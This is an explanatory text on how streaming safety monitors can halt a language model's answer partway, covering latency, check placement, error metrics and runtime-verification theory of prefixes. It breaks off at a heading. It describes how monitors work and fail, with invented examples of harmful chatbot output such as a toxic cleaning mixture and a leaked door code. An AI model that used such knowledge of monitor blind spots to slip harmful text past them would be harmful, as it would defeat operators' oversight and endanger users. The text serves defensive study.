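# Deciding when to halt a language model partway through its generation

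## How a language model's answer is written, streamed and checked

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer one to the public usually run other programs beside it, and some of these read the model's answers to catch harmful material. These programs are called monitors, or guardrails or safeguards in many papers. A monitor can read an answer once it is complete, or it can read along while the model is writing and halt the answer, which means ending its generation before the model would have ended it. Halting is hard because the monitor has to judge the whole answer from only part of it.

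### One token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) describes the usual way of choosing them. Designers start with single characters, find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, make that pair a new token, and repeat. Common words end up as single tokens. The vocabulary grows to on the order of ten thousand tokens, and several paragraphs of English come to a few hundred tokens.

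Writing is then a loop. The model takes the prompt *x* and the tokens so far, which together give it its context, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution:

$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

After drawing a token, the software appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At low temperature, nearly all the probability is on the most likely tokens, and in the limit the software always takes the top one, which is called greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs. So the part of an answer written so far, its prefix, usually has many possible continuations, some of which may be harmful while others are fine.

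The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or when the text reaches a length limit. Commercial services report which of these happened. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of documentation for developers, lists a natural ending, a token limit, a full context window (the most text the model can take in at once) and a refusal by safety classifiers as separate reasons. A monitor's halt is another way for the loop to end.

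The loop only appends tokens, which matters a good deal for monitoring. Baptista and colleagues note this about greedy decoding, and it also holds for plain sampling. If token 20 is a mistake, the model can write a correction at token 40, but it can't go back and remove token 20.

### Why products show text as the model writes it

A service could wait until the model finishes and then deliver the whole answer at once. OpenAI's programming interface does this by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*. Chat products almost always stream instead, sending each bit of text to the screen as it comes. The obvious reason is that users wait less. OpenAI's *Latency optimization*, a guide for developers, calls streaming the single most effective way to achieve this, because it cuts the wait to "a second or less". Users also finish reading sooner, since they read while the model writes.

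*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) timed a chat tool under several combinations of model, device and load. Median times to the first characters ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds with streaming and from 1.29 to 3.09 seconds without. Streaming didn't always help in the slowest cases, where the 95th percentile reached 20 seconds with streaming and 17 without.

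People seem to rate an answer more highly when they watch it appear. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. When a model had answered the same opening prompt before, the site randomly either streamed a fresh answer or showed the stored one all at once. The 265 texts that appeared both ways won 57% of their decisive votes when streamed and 29% when shown at once. Voters called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect. In a separate analysis of slow periods, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange reduced the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points.

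A service that checks every answer in full before showing any of it would probably be penalized both for the wait and for showing the text all at once. The size of the combined penalty is unknown, because the stored answers on compar:IA appeared with almost no wait. But services still have a strong incentive to stream, which makes monitoring awkward.

### Where the check goes

*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full detection, which judges an answer once it is complete, from partial detection, which judges it while the model is still writing. With full detection, the service can show the text before or after the verdict, so there are three possible arrangements.

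Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a stronger floor cleaner, and the model's full answer, if uninterrupted, would be: "Open a window before you start. Pour two cups of bleach into the bucket. Then add two cups of ammonia and stir. Mop the floor and leave it to dry." Mixing bleach and ammonia produces a toxic gas, so the answer is harmful. It has 30 words, and "ammonia" is the twentieth. In this example, each word is one token, the model writes five words a second, and checking the complete answer takes one second.

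If the service checks the answer before showing it, the user looks at an empty screen for seven seconds, then gets a refusal and never sees the recipe. Users who ask harmless questions also have to wait, and the wait grows with the length of the answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for a library of such checks, describes this approach as the default and recommends it where assurance matters most.

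If the service shows first and checks afterwards, the first word appears almost at once, "ammonia" appears at four seconds, the answer ends at six, and the whole text vanishes at seven. The dangerous instruction has then been on the screen for three seconds, which is long enough to read it or take a screenshot. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app would begin typing out information about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete it and put a stock message in its place. The purpose was political censorship, but the user sees the same sequence. A developer can also create the same problem by accident. OpenAI can return moderation scores along with an answer, but the scores arrive only after the full output is ready, so an application that streams and relies on them has already shown the whole answer.

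If the monitor reads during generation, it can flag the answer at "ammonia", four seconds in. The service then stops the model before it generates the last ten words. Anthropic runs a system like this. Its *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that intervene while an answer is streaming, after which the stream ends with the stop reason "refusal".

How much the user has seen by then depends on whether the service checks each piece of text before showing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options in Amazon's cloud service. In synchronous mode, the service keeps each chunk in a buffer, a store of text not yet shown, until the scan is done. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once a scan finds a problem. With word-sized chunks, the user of the floor-cleaner chatbot would see the answer stop at "Then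 add two cups of" in synchronous mode, and would also see "ammonia" in asynchronous mode.

Developers must also choose the size of the chunk to check. *SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking completed sentences rather than every token. It argues that fragments of a sentence carry too little meaning, so judging them produces unstable verdicts and frequent false positives. The paper is presenting a sentence-level monitor, so this argument supports its own design. In the floor cleaner example, waiting for the full sentence would delay the check by only two words, from "ammonia" to "stir".

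### Already harmful, or about to be

The monitor described so far checks whether the text is already harmful. It could also predict whether the finished text will be harmful, and the two results can easily differ.

The opening sentence, "Open a window before you start," is not harmful in itself. Its future risk, meaning the probability given the prefix that the finished answer will be harmful, depends on the conversation. If the user has asked for the strongest possible mixture and this particular model tends to oblige, perhaps 40 of 100 sampled completions go on to recommend ammonia, which puts the future risk at 40%. If the user has asked how to paint a bedroom, the same sentence might have a future risk near zero.

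In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) distinguish boundary detection, which looks for the earliest prefix that is already unsafe, from forecasting, which estimates whether the answer is likely to become harmful. Their example is the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may pass it because it contains no instructions yet, while a forecaster should score it high if the likely continuations are harmful. They also warn against training a monitor by labelling every prefix of a harmful answer "harmful", because openers such as "I" and "The" would then count as examples of harm, even though many harmless answers begin the same way.

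Forecasting allows an earlier halt, but it also stops some answers that would have been fine. With a future risk of 40%, halting at the sixth word also discards the sixty harmless completions out of the hundred. A perfect boundary detector never does this, but it can't act until some harmful text exists. With either method, the monitor's judgement is separate from the decision to act on it. *FreoStream* (2026) writes them as two variables at each token, a verdict of safe or unsafe and an action of continue or block. It blocks after one unsafe verdict, whereas other systems set a threshold on a risk score or wait for several alarms. According to the paper, monitors make two opposite errors because the rest of the answer isn't available yet. They block sensitive but harmless answers, and they let through harmful ones drawn out by a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's safety training).

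### Counting the mistakes

The monitor either halts an answer or lets it finish, and the answer is either harmful or not, which gives four possible outcomes. In live use, it can be unclear whether a halted answer counts as harmful, because nobody sees how it would have continued. Researchers mostly avoid this problem by replaying stored, complete answers to the monitor one token at a time, so they know the label for the whole answer from the start.

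Here are invented results for 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor halts | 90 (correct halt) | 45 (false alarm) |
| Monitor lets the answer finish | 10 (miss) | 855 (correct pass) |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers on which the monitor raises an alarm at any point, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The miss rate is the share of harmful answers on which it never raises one, here 10%. Recall is the other side of the miss rate, the share of harmful answers it does catch: 90%. Precision is the share of halts that were right, 90 out of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

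F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

Some researchers, including Li and colleagues, report macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers. Here the F1 for harmless answers is 0.97, and the macro F1 is 0.87.

Precision, and F1 with it, depends heavily on how common harmful answers are. If the same monitor, with its 5% false alarm rate and 10% miss rate, checks 10,000 answers of which only 100 are harmful, it makes 90 correct halts and 495 false alarms, and its precision drops to 15%. About 44% of the answers in the dataset that Li and colleagues built are harmful, so high precision there is weak evidence of high precision on a public service where harmful answers are rare. The false alarm rate and the miss rate are less affected by how common harm is, so they are more useful for predicting how a monitor will perform on such a service.

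Because the definition of a false alarm includes the words "at any point", a monitor that judges after every token has hundreds of chances to raise one, whereas a monitor that judges only the complete answer has one. If a monitor erred on one harmless token in a thousand, independently each time, it would raise a false alarm on 39% of harmless answers 500 tokens long. Real errors cluster on neighbouring tokens, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated checking would still raise the false alarm rate. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to judge complete answers. On complete answers, it had a false alarm rate of 6.7% and a miss rate of 7.7%. They then gave the same kind of judge growing prefixes and treated each as a complete answer, which is how several existing tools do partial detection. Misses fell to 1.6%, but false alarms rose to 36.8%. They attribute the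 rise to training the judge on complete texts and then using it on incomplete ones. The number of chances to be wrong presumably contributed too.

None of these measures depends on when the alarm comes. A monitor that fires on the last word of every harmful answer has the same F1 as one that fires on the first harmful word. Detection delay is how much of a harmful answer the model has written when the alarm comes. In the floor cleaner example, it is 20 words, or two thirds of the answer. Timing can also be measured relative to where the harm is, as Kavumba and colleagues do. They count an alarm as on time if it comes by the end of the sentence that annotators marked as the start of the harm, and late if it comes after that. If no alarm comes, they count a miss.

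The longer a monitor waits, the more evidence it has about where the answer is going, but the more of the answer the user may already have read. After "Open a window before you start", the monitor has almost no evidence, and the user has seen nothing dangerous. After "Then add two cups of", the next word could still be "water". That next word gives the monitor the evidence it needs, but the user sees it too unless the service is holding text back.

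Waiting longer before halting can raise a monitor's precision but lower its recall. Li and colleagues built a monitor that halts only after it has judged *k* tokens harmful. As they raised *k*, precision rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, because a harmful answer can end before the count reaches *k*. How long to wait depends partly on whether more text could change the verdict. After some prefixes, known as good or bad prefixes in the literature on checking running programs, no further text could change it.

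## What a finite prefix can settle about the whole sequence

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run. A monitor reads the program's actions one at a time and reports whether they meet a requirement. Researchers developed most of the theory for servers, controllers and other systems meant to run indefinitely, so the monitor only ever has a finite prefix of a sequence that may never end. A language model's answer ends, which changes some of the results, but the endless case is simpler and most of the ideas carry over.

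*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts this approach with model checking, which examines every possible run of a model of the system in advance. A monitor doesn't need a model, so it can check a system whose inner workings are unknown, but its verdict covers only the run it has read.

### True, false or undecided

Computer scientists call the requirement a property and treat it as the set of infinite sequences that meet it. After each step, the monitor returns a verdict of true, false or undecided. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these verdicts with a program that grants access to a shared resource. If the property is that no request arrives during the first second, and the first request arrives after two seconds, the verdict is true whatever happens later. If the property is that requests always come at least a second apart, two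 requests half a second apart make the verdict false. If every gap so far has been two seconds, the verdict on this second property is undecided, since the next request may come too soon.

In symbols, let *u* be the prefix so far and *L* the property. The verdict is

$$V(u)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } uw\in L \text{ for every infinite continuation } w\\ \text{false} & \text{if } uw\notin L \text{ for every infinite continuation } w\\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

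A prefix is called good if its verdict is true and bad if its verdict is false. These terms don't judge the content. If the property is "the answer contains a recipe for poison gas", a prefix that already contains the recipe is good. An undecided prefix is called ugly if all its extensions are also undecided, which means the monitor will never reach a verdict, however much more it reads.

Definite verdicts never change. If *u* is a bad prefix, every sequence that starts with *u* violates the property. When the system then adds *v*, every sequence that starts with *uv* also starts with *u*, so *uv* is bad too. The same argument works for good prefixes, so a monitor can stop reading once it reaches a definite verdict.

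*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) makes permanent verdicts part of the definition of a monitor. This excludes an ordinary finite automaton, which may accept a text after one symbol and reject it after the next. It would also exclude a harm classifier that scores each prefix afresh, because the classifier can flag a text and then clear it a few tokens later.

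The verdict also depends on which continuations count as possible. The classical theory assumes that any event can follow any other, but someone who knows more about the system can rule out some continuations and so settle more. In one of Bollig's examples, a system emits *p* for a while, then either a single *r* or a single *e* (an error), and after that only *p* forever. A monitor that uses this knowledge can return "true" for the property that an error never occurs as soon as it reads *r*, whereas no prefix could confirm that property without it.

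### Always, eventually, next, until

Most work in this area uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to state properties. LTL adds a few operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". Let *p* and *r* be statements that are true or false at each step.

- "Always *p*" means that *p* holds at every step from now on.
- "Eventually *p*" means that *p* holds now or at some later step.
- "Next *p*" means that *p* holds at the following step. At the start of a sequence, that is the second step.
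- "*p* until *r*" means that *r* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it.

"Always" and "eventually" can be nested. "Always eventually *p*" means that, however far the sequence has run, *p* will hold again, so *p* holds infinitely often. "Eventually always *p*" means that *p* holds at every step from some step onwards.

A safety property is one where every sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. The standard example is "always *p*". A co-safety property is one where every sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix, as with "eventually *p*". "Safety" is a technical term here too, and even "always insult the user" is a safety property, because a single polite step violates it. A property is monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes, meaning that every prefix can be extended to a good or a bad one.

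All safety properties are monitorable, because every prefix *u* either has a definite verdict or can be extended to a prefix that does. If every continuation of *u* satisfies the property, *u* is already good. Otherwise, some continuation *w* makes the whole sequence *uw* a violation, and because this is a safety property, *uw* has a bad prefix. If that bad prefix is longer than *u*, it is an extension of *u* with a definite verdict. If not, *u* is itself bad, because definite verdicts are permanent. Swapping "good" with "bad" and "satisfy" with "violate" gives the proof for co-safety properties.

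Bollig classifies eight formulas in this way. The last column of the table gives the definite verdicts that a monitor could ever return.

| Property | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable | Possible definite verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always *p* | yes | no | yes | false |
| Eventually *p* | no | yes | yes | true |
| Next *p* | yes | yes | yes | true, false |
| *p* until *r* | no | yes | yes | true, false |
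| Eventually *p*, or always *r* | no | no | yes | true |
| Next *p*, or infinitely often *p* | no | no | no | true |
| Infinitely often *p* | no | no | no | none |
| Eventually always *p* | no | no | no | none |

One step without *p* refutes "always *p*", but no finite run of steps with *p* can confirm it, since *p* might fail at the next step. Conversely, one step with *p* confirms "eventually *p*", but no finite run of steps without *p* can refute it.

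No finite prefix can settle "infinitely often *p*". However many times *p* has held so far, it may hold at every later step or at none, so every prefix is ugly, including the empty one. The same is true of a requirement that engineers care about, "every request is eventually followed by a grant". *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later request without a grant could contradict a verdict of "true", and a later grant could contradict a verdict of "false".

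Some monitorable properties are neither safety nor co-safety properties. One example is "eventually *p*, or always *r*". It is monitorable because, after any prefix, *p* could come at the next step, which would settle it. It is not a co-safety property because a sequence with *r* at every step and no *p* satisfies it, but no prefix proves this, since *r* could fail later with *p* never arriving. It is not a safety property because a sequence with neither *p* nor *r* at any step violates it, but no prefix proves this either, since *p* could still come.

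For the property "next *p*, or infinitely often *p*", the monitor returns "true" if *p* holds at the second step. If it doesn't, only "infinitely often *p*" can still make the property true, and the prefix is ugly. The property is therefore not monitorable, although some prefixes do settle it.

Havelund and Peled, in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, classify properties by whether a finite prefix can always, sometimes or never confirm them when they hold, and likewise refute them when they fail. A finite prefix can always confirm "*p* until *r*" when it holds, but can only sometimes refute it when it fails. A step with neither *p* nor *r*, before any *r* has occurred, refutes it. If *p* continues forever without *r*, the property fails, but no finite prefix shows this.

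### A monitor with three states

Suppose a bank wants its chatbot not to disclose any account details until it has confirmed the customer's identity. Each step of the conversation is a confirmation, a disclosure or something else, such as a greeting. A monitor for this property needs only three states.

The monitor starts in a state called "waiting", where the verdict is undecided. From there, a confirmation moves it to "cleared", where the verdict is true, and a disclosure moves it to "breached", where the verdict is false. Anything else leaves it in "waiting". The monitor never leaves "cleared" or "breached", because definite verdicts are permanent.

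In the first conversation, the chatbot greets the customer, confirms the customer's identity and then reads out a balance. The verdicts after these three steps are undecided, true and true. In the second, it greets the customer, reads out the balance and then asks for proof of identity and confirms it. The verdicts are undecided, false and false, because the late confirmation does not change the verdict.

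A third conversation could consist of small talk forever. It satisfies the property, since the chatbot discloses nothing, but the monitor stays in "waiting". None of its prefixes is ugly, because a confirmation or a disclosure could come at any step. Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict remains possible, so the monitor may never reach one.

The property is a safety property, because the conversation up to the first premature disclosure is a bad prefix. It is not a co-safety property, because endless small talk satisfies it but has no good prefix. If the bank also requires the chatbot to confirm the customer's identity at some point, the formula becomes "no disclosure until confirmation", in the strict sense of "until", and endless small talk violates it. This new property is a co-safety property but not a safety property. The same three-state monitor works for both properties, because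 they have the same good and bad prefixes. They differ only on conversations that never leave "waiting".

For a more complicated formula, software can build the monitor. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes the standard construction, by Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart. The software builds two automata and runs them side by side. One tracks whether the prefix can still be extended to satisfy the formula, and the other tracks whether it can still be extended to violate the formula. If both are possible, the verdict is undecided. If only satisfaction is possible, the verdict is true, and if only violation is possible, the verdict is false.

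### When the monitor stays undecided

The finished monitor also shows whether the property is monitorable. An ugly prefix leads to an undecided state from which no path reaches a definite one. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, calls such a state a "?-trap".

Developers often avoid properties with a trap. Ferrando and Cardoso think this is wasteful, since a monitor for such a property may still reach a verdict before it enters one. They propose running the monitor anyway and switching it off once it enters a trap. This frees memory and computing power, which may both be scarce on their example, a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. For "next *p*, or infinitely often *p*", their monitor would either return "true" at the second step or be switched off there.

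Another remedy is to change the property. No finite prefix can settle whether "every request is eventually followed by a grant", but "every request is followed by a grant within five time units" is a safety property, so the monitor returns "false" if the deadline passes without a grant. For some kinds of timed property, Grosen and colleagues also compute the minimum time that must pass before a definite verdict is possible, so there is no point in consulting the monitor earlier.

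Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart tried to make the undecided verdict more informative by splitting it into "presumably true" and "presumably false", according to what the answer would be if the sequence ended now. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, criticise this with the example of a light that flashes on and off. Its regular flashing suggests that the property "the light is on infinitely often" is true, but the presumptive verdict depends only on whether the light is on at the last observation, so it flips at every step. For a safety property, the split adds nothing, since the answer is "presumably true" until a violation occurs.

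Similarly, Camerlo and Dagnino (2026) show in *The Complexity of Being Monitorable* that, for finite strings that may still grow, the property "the string ends in *b*" is not monitorable, because after any prefix the next symbol can make it true or false. The property "the string contains an *a*" does not have this problem, because it stays true once an *a* appears.

### How the definitions developed

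In 1977, Leslie Lamport informally described safety as something bad never happening, and liveness as something good eventually happening. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made this precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They defined a safety property as one that some finite prefix refutes whenever it fails, and a liveness property as one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. A finite prefix can therefore never refute a liveness property, but it can confirm some of them. For example, "eventually *p*" is a liveness property that is also co-safety, meaning that some finite prefix confirms it whenever it holds. "Infinitely often *p*" is a liveness property that no finite prefix can confirm.

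Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad and colleagues give a different proof, which they checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. For any property *P*, let *S* contain every sequence that has no bad prefix for *P*, and let *M* contain everything in *P* and everything outside *S*. Then *P* is the intersection of *S* and *M*. *S* is a safety property, because a sequence can fall outside it only by having a bad prefix. *M* is a liveness property, because any prefix can be extended into it. A prefix that is not bad for *P* has some continuation in *P*, and every continuation of a bad prefix lies outside *S*, so in both cases the prefix has a continuation in *M*.

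For "*p* until *r*", the safety part is that *p* holds for as long as *r* has not occurred, and the liveness part can be "eventually *r*". A property has the same bad prefixes as its safety part, so a monitor that returns "false" only when a violation is certain can detect only violations of the safety part.

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced the terms "good prefix" and "bad prefix" in *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (2001). In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property monitorable after a given prefix if some extension of that prefix settles whether the property holds. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart added the term "ugly prefix", for a prefix that no extension can settle, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly, but How Ugly Is Ugly?* (2007). They counted a property as monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes.

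### Some prefix, or every prefix

Because Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a prefix, later researchers had to decide which prefixes should count. Amjad and colleagues credit them with the definition under which a property is monitorable if at least one prefix settles it. Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz (2015), in *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata*, credit them with the definition under which a verdict must remain reachable from every prefix. Aceto and colleagues list both definitions and say that the field has no generally accepted notion of monitorability.

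There are at least four definitions in use, from the weakest to the strictest:

| What the definition demands | Example that passes | Example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Some prefix settles the property | next *p*, or infinitely often *p* | infinitely often *p* |
| Every prefix can be extended to one that settles it | eventually *p*, or always *r* | next *p*, or infinitely often *p* |
| A prefix reveals every violation, or a prefix reveals every satisfaction | always *p* | eventually *p*, or always *r* |
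| A prefix settles the property on every sequence | next *p* | always *p* |

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Grosen and colleagues call a property "strongly monitorable" if every prefix can be extended to reach a verdict, while Amjad and colleagues use the term only if every sequence gets a verdict. Amara and colleagues use plain "monitorable" for the third definition, which for untimed properties amounts to being a safety or a co-safety property.

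Aceto and colleagues consider the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached". Every prefix can be extended to a bad one by adding a failure, so the property is monitorable in the usual sense. But a system that never fails and never reaches success violates the property without the monitor ever reporting it. As the table of formulas showed, a monitor for "eventually *p*, or always *r*" can never return "false", although that property is also monitorable in this sense. So for someone who wants to stop a system when it breaks a rule, knowing that the rule is a safety property is more useful than knowing that it is monitorable.

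The usual definition has another weakness, which Diekert and colleagues call "somewhat puzzling". Any property of sequences built from *a* and *b*, even an unmonitorable one, becomes monitorable if the alphabet gains a third symbol *c* that the system never uses. This is because a *c* would settle the property as false, and a *c* could in theory appear at any step. They give the example of text encoded in seven-bit ASCII, a standard character code with 33 non-printable characters. A monitor that checked for only one of these would satisfy the definition but be nearly useless, since it wouldn't even detect the other 32.

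Every property built from safety and co-safety properties with "and" and "or" is monitorable, but some monitorable properties can't be built this way. Amjad and colleagues use the same trick to construct one. They take a property *X* over *a* and *b* that is not such a combination and form "*X* holds, or *c* occurs at some step". The new property is monitorable, because a *c* can still occur after any prefix and confirm it, and it still isn't a combination of safety and co-safety properties. Bauer reports that Yliès Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the monitorable properties are exactly these combinations, and later corrected this.

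### Combining properties

If two properties are monitorable, so are "both hold", "at least one holds", and the negation of either. Negation swaps good and bad prefixes. For "both hold", Amjad and colleagues argue that any prefix can be extended until it settles the first property. If that property is false, "both hold" is false too. If it is true, the prefix can be extended further until it settles the second property. The first verdict is permanent, so this also settles "both hold". "At least one holds" follows from the other two cases.

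A conjunction of infinitely many monitorable properties may not be monitorable. For every number *n*, "at least *n* *a*'s occur" is monitorable, because a monitor can confirm it once the *n*th *a* appears. But all of these properties hold together exactly when *a* occurs infinitely often, which no monitor can settle.

Two properties can also each meet the weak definition, which requires only one settled prefix, when their conjunction does not. "Next *p*, or infinitely often *r*" has a good prefix, and so does "next not *p*, or infinitely often *r*". Requiring both gives "infinitely often *r*", because *p* can't both hold and fail at the second step, and no finite prefix settles whether *r* holds infinitely often. The weak definition is therefore risky for a developer who builds a specification from parts and checks only the parts.

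Combining separate verdicts on the parts of a formula can miss a verdict that the whole formula has. For example, "infinitely often *a*, or eventually always not *a*" is true of every sequence, so a correct monitor returns "true" before reading anything. But no finite prefix settles either half, so two separate monitors would stay undecided forever. Software has to build the monitor from the whole formula to avoid this.

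### How hard it is to check in advance

The direct way to check whether a property is monitorable before deploying a monitor for it is to build the monitor and look for a trap. This can take a lot of computation, because translating an LTL formula into an automaton can make it exponentially larger, and making that automaton deterministic can add a second exponential. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2018), which covers a more fault-tolerant version of the logic, notes that this doubly exponential bound is tight for LTL. It also tests monitorability in practice by checking that the smallest possible monitor has no trap.

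It may be possible to answer the question without building the monitor. How hard this is depends partly on how the developer writes the property down. The developer could use a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often. For these automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Bauer showed that the problem takes only polynomial time if the automaton is deterministic.

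For LTL formulas, the exact difficulty of deciding monitorability is less clear. Bauer's 2010 paper gives a proof that the problem is PSPACE-complete here too. In 2015, Diekert and colleagues treated the question as open, stating only that the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE and that exponential memory is enough to solve it. They also showed that testing whether a formula is a liveness property is EXPSPACE-complete, and so needs exponential memory in the worst case. Earlier papers, including Bauer's, had put that problem in PSPACE. In their acknowledgements, they thank Bauer for telling them in 2012 that the published proofs on liveness were not convincing. Bollig's 2026 notes still give the 2015 bounds for monitorability.

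Monitorability can be harder to decide when a property includes time limits. Grosen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide it for every property given by a nondeterministic automaton with clocks, although an algorithm does exist for a deterministic kind of automaton with clocks.

None of this seems to cause much trouble in practice, because people write short formulas. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) introduces Monic, a tool that decides whether an LTL formula is monitorable. On an ordinary laptop, Monic checked all 97 common specification patterns it was tested on in 0.07 seconds. Its result differed from previously published results for one formula.

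### Properties of several sequences

The properties discussed so far are ones that a single sequence either has or lacks, but equal treatment depends on how sequences compare. Suppose a shop requires its chatbot to give any two customers the same answer when they ask the same question. One customer asks how long she has to return a coat, and the chatbot replies that she has 30 days. However long this conversation goes on, it can neither violate nor confirm the requirement by itself, because that also depends on what the chatbot tells other customers.

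Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of sequences, so a monitor can test each sequence separately, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of sequences and holds or fails for a whole collection of runs. Some hyperproperties only require every run to obey an ordinary rule, and one run can be enough to prove that such a requirement is violated. Proving a violation generally takes at least two runs when the requirement compares runs with each other.

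A property that compares a fixed number of runs can be treated as a property of a single sequence. For example, a monitor can read two conversations in parallel and treat each pair of steps as one step. "The two replies are always the same" is then a safety property of the paired sequence, and the first difference refutes it.

If there is no limit on the number of conversations, the monitor can refute equal treatment but never confirm it, because the next customer might get a different answer. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) extends good and bad prefixes to sets of sequences, for both bounded and unlimited numbers of runs. Deciding whether a formula is monitorable is PSPACE-complete for a bounded number of runs, and also for unlimited runs if the formula doesn't mix "for all runs" with "for some run". Some formulas that do mix them can't be confirmed or refuted from any finite set of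 conversations. One example is "for every conversation, there is another with a different customer and the same reply", because a missing match could still arrive later, and so could a new conversation that has no match.

A monitor that reads only one customer's conversation can't raise a justified alarm about unequal treatment, however accurate it is. It needs a record of other conversations, or a second run of the model with the customer's details changed. The developer also has to decide what counts as the same answer, because a language model's wording varies from run to run and a requirement of word-for-word equality would fail almost immediately.

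## Applying these results to text written by a language model

The classical theory assumes that the sequence never ends, that the monitor reads every event correctly and that any event can follow any other. But a language model's answer ends, usually within a few thousand tokens. A classifier has to decide whether the words amount to, say, a disclosure, and it can be wrong. The model also makes some continuations far more likely than others.

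### The last token decides everything

Every property of the finished text has a definite verdict by the time the model writes its end-of-sequence token, because the text is then complete. Since the model could stop after any prefix, every property is trivially monitorable. Even "the string ends in *b*", Camerlo and Dagnino's example of an unmonitorable property, gets a verdict when the string ends.

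Properties still differ in how early the verdict comes. For a complete answer *y* of *n* tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token, the decision point is

$$d(y)=\min\{\,t : V(y_1\dots y_t)\neq \text{undecided}\,\}$$

where *V* is the verdict from the previous section, except that it now ranges over continuations that end. The decision point is never later than *n*. If the verdict turns false well before *n*, a halt can spare the user the rest of the answer. If it turns false only at *n*, the model has already finished.

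On an endless sequence, a monitor can never reach a verdict on the requirement that every claim eventually gets a source, for the same reason as with "every request is eventually followed by a grant". Suppose a model answers a question about a bridge with four claims in 60 tokens, then lists a source for each in another 20. A second answer has the same first 60 tokens but ends there. The monitor can't distinguish the two answers from those 60 tokens, so it can detect that the second fails the requirement only after generation has ended, when it is too late to halt the model.

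A length limit can make the verdict available slightly earlier. If the limit is 500 tokens, the model has written 495, and the four missing sources would take at least 20 tokens, the answer is already certain to fail. A deadline helps much more, as it does with requests and grants. The requirement "every claim has a source by the end of the next sentence" can fail in the middle of an answer, when halting is still useful.

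Halting can also cause the violation. If the monitor halts the first answer at token 60 for some other reason, the user gets four claims without sources, although the complete answer would have included all the sources. Because halting ends the text, it can break any requirement that something must still happen, but it can't break a requirement that something must never appear, since it adds no text.

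Developers who write rules for answers often use a version of LTL for finite sequences, in which "always" means "at every step up to the last". Some formulas change their meaning in this version. "Always eventually *p*" and "eventually always *p*" mean different things on endless sequences, but on finite ones both mean that *p* holds at the last step, because "eventually *p*" at that step can only mean that *p* holds now.

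### Harm that later text can repair

Whether a halt comes in time also depends on what the developer means by harm. Suppose a visitor asks an apartment building's chatbot for a neighbour's door code, and it replies, "The code for flat 12 is 4471. Sorry, I should not have shared that." If each word is a token, the harm occurs at the seventh token. The six-word prefix isn't bad, because the next word could be "private", but the apology can't undo the harm once the visitor has read "4471". "The user never sees the door code" is therefore a safety property, and the verdict "false" comes halfway through the answer.

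This property concerns the text on the user's screen, so the monitor can still prevent the violation while "4471" is in a buffer.

Suppose a health chatbot writes: "Antibiotics cure a cold in two days. That is what many people believe, and it is wrong. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work on viruses." The first sentence is false, but the answer as a whole is accurate. If the requirement is that the finished answer must not mislead, almost no opening is a bad prefix, including this one, because a correction could always follow. A monitor that halts the model after the first sentence leaves the user with the false claim and without the correction.

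These two kinds of harm need different monitors. A monitor for exposure should act on the first dangerous detail, regardless of what might come later. A monitor for misleading answers has to wait or estimate how likely a correction is. It isn't always obvious which monitor to use. In the floor cleaner example, the model might follow the recipe with "Never actually do this, because the mixture produces a toxic gas." Someone worried about accidents might consider the answer repaired, but someone worried about deliberate misuse would not.

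A deadline for the correction would allow an earlier verdict here too, but it would rule out an answer that spends a whole paragraph describing a common myth before refuting it.

### When the monitor misreads the text

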